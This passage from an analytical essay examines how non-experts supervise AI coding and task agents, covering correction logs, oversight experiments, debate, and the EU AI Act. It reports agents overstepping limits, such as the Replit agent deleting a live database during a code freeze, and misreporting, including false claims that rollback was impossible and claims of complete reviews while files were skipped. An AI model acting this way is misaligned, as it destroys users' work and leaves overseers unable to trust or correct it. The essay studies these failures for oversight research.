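It's hard to say how often users had to correct their agents. Tang and colleagues count about one episode for every eight user messages in code editors and one for every 20 on the command line. They cite an earlier study of one of their two collections, which found that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang's filter was strict, and one episode can include several complaints, so the rate depends heavily on what researchers count.

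The problem is visibly resolved in only 9.3% of the episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed it after the user objected; in 5.5% the user took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety currently depends on developers' oversight. They may be right, but the method would produce similar figures almost regardless, because an episode enters the data only if the user objected. Mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained would usually be missing from the data.

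In 90.5% of episodes the user lost only time or trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleted work that had not been saved. These labels are rough, since the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

Causes are harder to identify from the logs. The study attributes 36.5% of episodes to a failure to follow instructions, which does little more than restate the problem when an agent has broken an instruction. In another 26.9%, a strong model with access to the whole conversation couldn't determine the cause, and this share rose to about half for faulty code and false reports. So well over half of the episodes had no real diagnosis.

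Unnoticed errors are a bigger problem when such logs are used to study non-specialists. If a beginner notices only a quarter of the mistakes a programmer would, the beginner's agent looks four times as reliable in the logs. False reports of success are probably among the most undercounted errors, because they appear in the log only if the user discovers them.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of episodes. The fall could mean that agents improved or that users stopped looking closely. Fewer complaints also don't necessarily mean safer sessions. Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message than editor sessions, but when the agent did cause damage, it reached beyond the code to the wider project or outside services in 39% of cases, compared with 14% in editors.

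### What experienced users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to study what users do while an agent is running. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn off these requests, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.)

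Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The stated reasons for interrupting fit this interpretation reasonably well. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users already had enough help to continue on their own.

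The figures clearly show that people delegate more and that some people who delegate still watch. They don't show whether these people supervise any better, because a newcomer who refuses a bad action has intervened just as much as an expert who interrupts one. If refusals fall as interruptions rise, experienced users may be intervening less overall. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests, but like Ruth's and Daniel's acceptance rates, that figure can't show how well people supervise without a count of the bad actions they approved.

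Anthropic offers two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. The experienced users may also have differed from the rest from the start, because they used the tool so heavily. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

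Experience with Claude Code is different from programming skill, and only programming skill had a detectable link with catching silent faults in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Users also need some technical knowledge to add technical context, which is the most common reason for interrupting.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions could help non-specialists because they don't depend on the user noticing a problem. However, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and a user who doesn't understand the options may just pick the first.

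People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision matters more. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The company, which sells the agent, concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. The approval data give some support to the idea that such a rule would become a formality. But Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, so its users' habits may not suit work where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

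### How non-coders say they check their software

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed people who do "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language, judging it mainly by running it, and asking the AI again when it fails. The 162 respondents, recruited online, were split evenly among people with no programming background, novices who had taken a course or done small projects, and professionals. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, and only one of the 54 non-developers used the coding agent Cursor, so many of the responses probably describe work with a chatbot rather than an agent.

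The table gives each group's median answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
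| When there's an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again, and more likely than either of the other groups to give up because they couldn't understand the code. They also left more of the work to the AI and gave it less context, such as examples or files.

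When asked how often they check code before using it, about 45% of professionals said they always do, and about 45% of novices said "often". Non-developers' answers were spread more towards the low end, and they were the only group in which anyone said "never".

Fawzy and colleagues describe a possible gap between perception and action, in which everyone knows that AI code can be faulty but people with less experience can't do as much about it. This fits the coding experiment, where nearly everyone made some extra check but beginners still missed most of the silent faults. However, people can agree that AI code is often fragile without knowing where it is likely to break. "I test it carefully" can describe a professional who writes tests for unusual inputs or a shop owner who opens the app and presses every button, so the similar answers in the third row may refer to very different checks.

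The researchers also tested which part of experience matters. When they adjusted for how long people had used AI tools and how many hours a week they coded with and without them, the group someone belonged to no longer predicted checking, prompting again or giving up. People who did more coding without AI checked more often and relied less on prompting again. Coding a lot may teach people to check, or people who like checking may code more. Being a professional may still make a difference, because the adjustment removes much of what separated the groups. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals coded without it for at least 11 hours a week.

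All of these findings are self-reported, and professionals may exaggerate how often they check because they know they should. The grouping is also a little imprecise, since 25 of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare had described their experience differently four weeks earlier.

### Asking for what you see

The weaknesses that survey respondents agreed on in general terms become more specific in work by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) and recorded every failure they came across up to November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns:

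| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | A calendar appears as one long column instead of a grid |
| Keeping track of changes | A task dragged down a to-do list ends up in the wrong place |
| Business rules | A discount applies to the wrong amount |
| Stored data | The app looks up a ticket by the wrong identifier |
| Outside services | A made-up access key causes a request to fail |
| Security | Ordinary users receive private information |
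| Repeated code | The same set-up code appears in two places |
| Awareness of the whole project | The agent changes one part and forgets another |
| Error handling | The app hides an error from its user |

DAPLab's explanation is that users describe what they see, while agents act on code. In its journal app example, the user presses a button for an AI summary of the day's entry and gets the stock phrase "Today was a good day…". The agent had put in a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request failed and the app displayed its default text. A user who complains that the summary is too vague is describing the screen accurately but not mentioning the key, and the agent may respond by writing a livelier stock phrase. Wang and Wang's evaluator had the same difficulty with missing trees in the Blender experiment.

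The explanation fits some patterns better than others. With business rules, the user may have stated the rule clearly. In DAPLab's example, an order over $40 should get 10% off the whole total, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A single $50 item comes to $45 either way, but two $30 items should cost $54 and the app charges $60. As with the refunds in the coding experiment, someone who can't read code could catch this with the right test order. Repeated code is harder to catch by testing, because it may not affect anything on the screen until someone has to change it.

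DAPLab considers errors in business rules and error handling the most serious and common, largely because they are silent. Its method finds such failures well because the researchers used the applications thoroughly and could inspect how they worked. But it gives no rates, and computer scientists wrote the prompts, so it shows which failures non-specialists would encounter but not how many of them would notice.

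### Developers who know the code

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on 33 real issues in projects they had contributed to. The developers gave up on four issues for external reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29. That rate is weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

Developers who divided an issue into parts and had the agent do one at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. No split of the 29 issues and 16 successes into two groups produces both percentages. Some developers switched strategy partway, which may have affected the count. Developers also chose their own strategies, so the issues they handed over whole may have differed from the rest.

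Developers also resolved a larger share of issues when they contributed their own knowledge or code. They resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent their own knowledge of the project, and 2 of the 7 where they only passed on the issue description or error messages. They resolved 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some of the code themselves, compared with 5 of the 15 where they didn't. A non-coder can divide a job into parts, but has no project knowledge to add and can't write any of the code.

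The developers also checked the agent's work by reading its code changes, which non-coders can't do. They read the changes 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. Several distrusted the explanations. One complained that if he tells the agent its change is wrong, "it will revert that change", whether or not he is right. Another got better results by asking whether a change might have bad consequences instead of saying that it would.

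Knowing the code didn't make debugging easy. Developers resolved only 5 of 13 ordinary bugs, but they resolved all five user-interface bugs, where they could see on the screen whether a fix had worked. Five bugs is a small sample, but it suggests that seeing the result matters even for people who can read the underlying code.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's posts and screenshots and the replies from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

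Lemkin had spent nine days building a web app entirely on Replit, which also hosted the database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He knew more about software than most people who build apps this way. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, he recalled that the first rule his technical chief taught him was never to touch the production database (the live one with the real data). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change.

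He could therefore see that the agent had broken his instructions, and that part of the diagnosis was easy. For the cause and the chances of recovery, he had the agent's answers, which were much less reliable:

| What the agent said | How it held up |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data without permission | Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data |
| It had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment" | Nobody could check this |
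| Rollback was impossible, and it had destroyed every version of the database | False |

Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he restored the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit.

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, which notes that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Some caution about trying it was reasonable, since the guide also warned that a rollback discards everything done after the chosen point. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeats the false claim that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also reports Masad's statement that the company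 had backups.

Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about recovery or not known what options existed. Like the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, he was in a poor position to tell which. If the agent didn't know, Replit could fix the harness so that it gave the agent accurate information about the platform.

The agent's confession that it panicked is harder to evaluate because it sounds so candid. We tend to believe people who admit to panicking because people don't usually invent discreditable things about themselves, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a language model. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent made its admissions "when pushed", and Kumar's developers had found that their agent would agree with whatever they had last told it. The agent may have said it "panicked" only because people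 who apologize after being accused usually give that sort of reason.

Believing that the agent panicked also leads people to the wrong repair. They may try to keep it calm, perhaps by repeating the rules in capital letters, or decide that it can't be trusted and stop using it. The fault Masad described was that an agent working in development had been able to delete data from production, which he said "should never be possible". Replit began separating the development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their live code. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

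These changes would have helped whatever caused the model's behavior. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a code freeze can still ruin the development copy, but the real contacts survive. Before that, the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and Tang's logs suggest that agents break explicit instructions fairly often. Lemkin couldn't have made this fix with any prompt, because it required changing Replit's platform.

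One incident can't show how common such failures are. Permanent damage was very rare in Tang's logs, and Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Lemkin's case also reached the press because the damage was dramatic and he had an audience. If the agent had instead mixed up the phone numbers of 30 contacts, he might never have asked it about the error and so might have had no confession to post.

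## What non-specialists can supervise, and with what help

An agent's mistake usually does its harm once the user accepts it. The share of tasks that end in an accepted error is

(1 − success rate) × (1 − detection rate)

where the success rate is the agent's and the detection rate is the share of its failures that the user notices. Some illustrative numbers show how one can cancel out the other. If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and the user notices 60% of its failures, the user accepts an error in 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of tasks. Suppose a better agent succeeds at 90%, but the user has got used to good work and notices only 20% of the failures. The result is 0.10 × 0.80, which is still 8%. The user has fewer jobs to redo (2 in 100 instead of 12), but just as many errors get through.

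Detection could also fall without anyone relaxing. If developers fix the obvious faults first, the failures that remain will be harder to spot.

Someone who checks nothing accepts every error, so an agent that succeeded 92% of the time would match both of these users without any supervision. Better agents may eventually make supervision unnecessary for low-stakes errands. But the formula counts all errors equally, even though a deleted database is worse than a wrong seat on a train. It also leaves out the correct results that a user rejects, and those rejections can do more harm than the errors the user catches would have done.

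### People judging a model that knows more than they do

"Scalable oversight" is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one experimental design, called sandwiching, the model sits between non-experts, who use it on a task they couldn't do alone, and experts, who score the result.

In an early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data for *Confirmation bias* (2025), they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

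Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer. Each of 192 people got four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants talked to an old OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always correct. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

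They lost those four points by rejecting right answers. The reported figures imply that participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (38%), but incorrectly on about 100 of the 576 it had got right (18%). Right answers were three times as common, so participants lost more of them than they gained, despite the lower rate. This imbalance can worsen as systems improve. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who catches half of its errors but also rejects 3% of its good results will reject slightly more good results than bad ones. Rejecting an agent's good result often leads only to a second look, though, whereas in this experiment it meant giving a wrong answer.

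Participants showed skill in 40 of the 72 catches, either getting the model to contradict itself or piecing the answer together from its responses. In another 20, the model happened to give the right answer this time.

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not reliably higher than the other group's 69%. In a second study, people could research GPT-4's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. So letting people look things up, which many experiments forbid, doesn't necessarily protect them from trusting wrong answers. People who start from the AI's answer may mostly search for support for it.

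The shortfall also appears in other tasks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, adding the person typically lowered the score.

### Two AIs arguing before a lay judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the true side an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

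*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives one reason for debate's advantage over consultancy. Many human judges went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can bring up.

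In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

In the newest of these studies with human judges, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about little-known scientific or technological developments, read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

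The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people, and they started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the rise may just reflect an unluckily low start. Two other groups, who also read a debate before discussing it, started at about 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Together, the three groups went from about 48% to 59%. Debate seems to help, but about four in ten judges still chose the wrong statement.

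The judges' confidence did predict their accuracy. Judgments made after a debate with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion didn't improve accuracy further. Most people who supervise an agent do so alone, so they can't combine votes.

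Non-specialists could ask another AI to judge instead, but the results were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate should help most when the debaters know more than the judge and can point to something the judge can check. Even then, the judge starts with a question and two possible answers, one of which is right, and a person looking at a long agent run has neither. The shop owner whose agent used April's spreadsheet for her March tax form might ask two AIs to debate whether the form or the arithmetic was at fault. Whichever won, she would have the wrong diagnosis. A debate about whether the March total was right would be more useful, because the debater arguing that it was wrong could point to the dates in the spreadsheet. But that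 debater would have to find the dates first, and the owner would have to ask for the debate before she had any reason to doubt the total.

Debate may also help less as the debaters get better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which debate was the most successful of four kinds of oversight, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Training a model on the approval of lay judges can also make its wrong answers more convincing, because the training rewards whatever persuades the judges.

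### Handing the diagnosis to an AI

A user who can't read a trace may ask an AI what went wrong. Under the right conditions, the AI almost always finds the fault. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 faults, each on a single line, in short Python programs. Agents running three current models read the code and a description of what it should do, then named the faulty line correctly 98.2% to 99.9% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar, the agents still found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults.

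Most of these programs were shorter than 25 lines and came with a precise description of the correct behaviour. The prompt also told the agent that there was exactly one bug, so it didn't have to determine whether a bug existed and had no reason to question the description.

Long agent runs have none of these advantages. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps, or recorded that there was none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of the runs. A chatbot's confident explanation of a ten-line function therefore deserves much more trust than its confident explanation of an agent's hours of web browsing.

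The AI also has to look for problems. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs to play arcade games, manage the capacity of an online service or compile a daily report. The programs would run without an agent watching, and the agents had to write checks that would raise an alarm if something their program relied on stopped being true. The researchers then changed the environment, for instance by altering what an action did, and counted a failure when a program lost more than half of its performance.

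| Task | Failures that Codex's checks missed |
|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% |
| Service capacity | 64% |
| Daily report | 89% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% (8 failures) |

(Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running gpt-6.1-sol.)

When Cao and colleagues called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm. It fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the service task and all 55 in the report task. They counted a failure as repaired if Codex recovered at least half of the original performance. That is a low bar, although the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81% of their original performance. Some weaker models often failed to make the repair even when called.

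In the study of web errands by Liu and colleagues, telling an agent to retry after a failed check hardly helped, because it tended to repeat its error. Codex is much newer, and it could run the program under the changed conditions and test each revision. A non-specialist may only need to tell such an agent that the program has stopped working.

A simple check on results also worked better than most of the agents' own checks. It raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number, and it missed 7% to 9% of the failures in the two arcade games and the service task. A shop owner can do much the same by noticing that this month's total is half of last month's. But the check works only when results can be counted, and in the report task the program had no way to observe whether its report was correct.

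Instructions also made a large difference for Codex. When the researchers told it that only its own checks would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures. A user can easily tell an agent this, but can't assume that it worked.

A user also can't rely on an agent's statement that it has checked everything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

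### Practical aids and what they cost

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, investigates which safeguards could have caught real failures. Its researchers had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each fault from its origin to its symptom. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. When agents responded to signs of trouble, they usually made a new plan based on the same false belief.

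| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A written agreement on the task, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the real state of files or websites | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These percentages come from a language model's labels of which safeguards would have helped. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. The ranking is still informative. The top-ranked safeguards bring in evidence the agent overlooked or clarify what the user wanted, and a person can do some of both without technical knowledge.

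Tests score low, presumably because many of the tasks were questions with nothing to run. Where tests are possible, they are more useful if they don't depend on the agent's own information. The paper cites an experiment by Zanolini (2026) on AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. The shop owner would therefore learn more from her bank statement than from a second AI that reads the same spreadsheet.

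It makes sense to ask the agent to state its assumptions, because nearly a third of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied began with a false premise. The shop owner could immediately correct a statement like "I am using sales_new as the March file." The direct evidence is weaker, since the final trace display listed requirements and assumptions but didn't help people catch more errors. An agent can also leave out the assumption that matters.

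Reversible actions limit the damage from an error but don't help a person notice it. Restoring the agent to the point just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Undoing and retrying can even cause harm when an action has already reached the outside world. For example, the agent may pay a bill twice. In one benchmark that the paper cites, agents that retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. It is safer to have the agent draft a payment or email and have a person check it before releasing it.

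Users who lack the knowledge to check an agent's work can have an expert review selected cases, but this can take a lot of the expert's time. *READY or Not*, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI, estimates how much. The researchers had AI agents audit 750 patient cases, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each agent, they looked for the cheapest policy for deciding which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

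GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The policy was presumably better at picking out Sonnet 5's mistakes than GPT-5.4's. So a buyer can't infer from an agent's accuracy how much supervision it will need.

The target was also only about three points above what the agents achieved alone. If reviewers never made mistakes, sending them about 12% or 13% of cases at random would have closed the gap. The actual shares were much higher, probably because the researchers allowed for fallible reviewers or required convincing results on new cases. Having experts review a third of the work produced a small improvement, and a person working at home may have no expert to ask.

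Short runs are already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2026) of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These figures don't show how well the practice works. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues analysed, a pause at step ten would often have come after the decisive error but before the first sign of trouble. In those cases, the user could have corrected the run early, but would have had to look for an error without any visible sign of one.

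A small model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates how much such corrections could help. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If someone also has a 25% chance of finding and removing the error at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, and few users could repair errors at that rate, but automatic checks could help.

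### The case for lay supervision

Users know their own goals best. An accountant can check a tax form more reliably than the shop owner can, but may not know that "sales_new" is the April file. A family planning a trip knows whether it would rather save money or avoid a six o'clock flight, and an expert reviewer would have to ask them about such preferences. Lay supervision also costs less than expert review and is available whenever the user is. A user who notices only 40% of failures still cuts the accepted errors by 40%.

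The difficulty is getting those goals into the instructions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their system breaks a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into smaller decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system adapts its later questions to these answers, then writes a detailed list of requirements.

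A language model scored how many of the intended requirements appeared in the final document:

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% comes from comparing the last two columns for Gemini. Free conversation had made Gemini's documents worse, so the gain over no conversation was about 19%. For Claude, that gain was very small. Still, structured questions gave the best result for all three models, and non-specialists can often answer them.

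A language model simulated nearly all of the users, working from a full description of the intended website. Real people often don't know what they want in that much detail until they see something they dislike. The only real user in the main test was a non-expert who worked through 10 cases. The documents got closer to the target as this person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal.

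### Whether a lay overseer could meet Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

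These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties would cover an office manager who supervises an agent that ranks job applicants, but not someone who has an agent book a private holiday.

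That manager could learn to stop or overrule the agent, if the software has controls for doing so. Teaching people about automation bias is easy but may achieve little on its own. When Ventura and colleagues warned people about an AI's weaknesses, the warning had no clear effect on how much they trusted it.

Watching for anomalies and interpreting the output correctly are much harder. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the silent faults, and the office manager may know less about ranking software than those programmers knew about Python. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people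 anchored on the number.

The book recommends telling overseers that they may override the system, training them on cases it is known to get wrong, and showing them its confidence and limits when they decide. It also advises employers not to penalise people whose overrides slow down the work. This kind of training might help, as the programmers fixed more of the silent faults after ground-truth feedback, though they had also had more practice by then.

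On this evidence, an untrained lay overseer probably couldn't do what Article 14 describes. A manager who knows hiring well and has trained on the system's past mistakes might catch a badly misjudged application. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation could appoint such a person without finding out how many errors they miss. Some errors also show only across many cases. If the agent slightly marked down everyone from one district, the manager could read each application carefully and find nothing wrong. Finding that fault would require comparing scores across hundreds of applicants.
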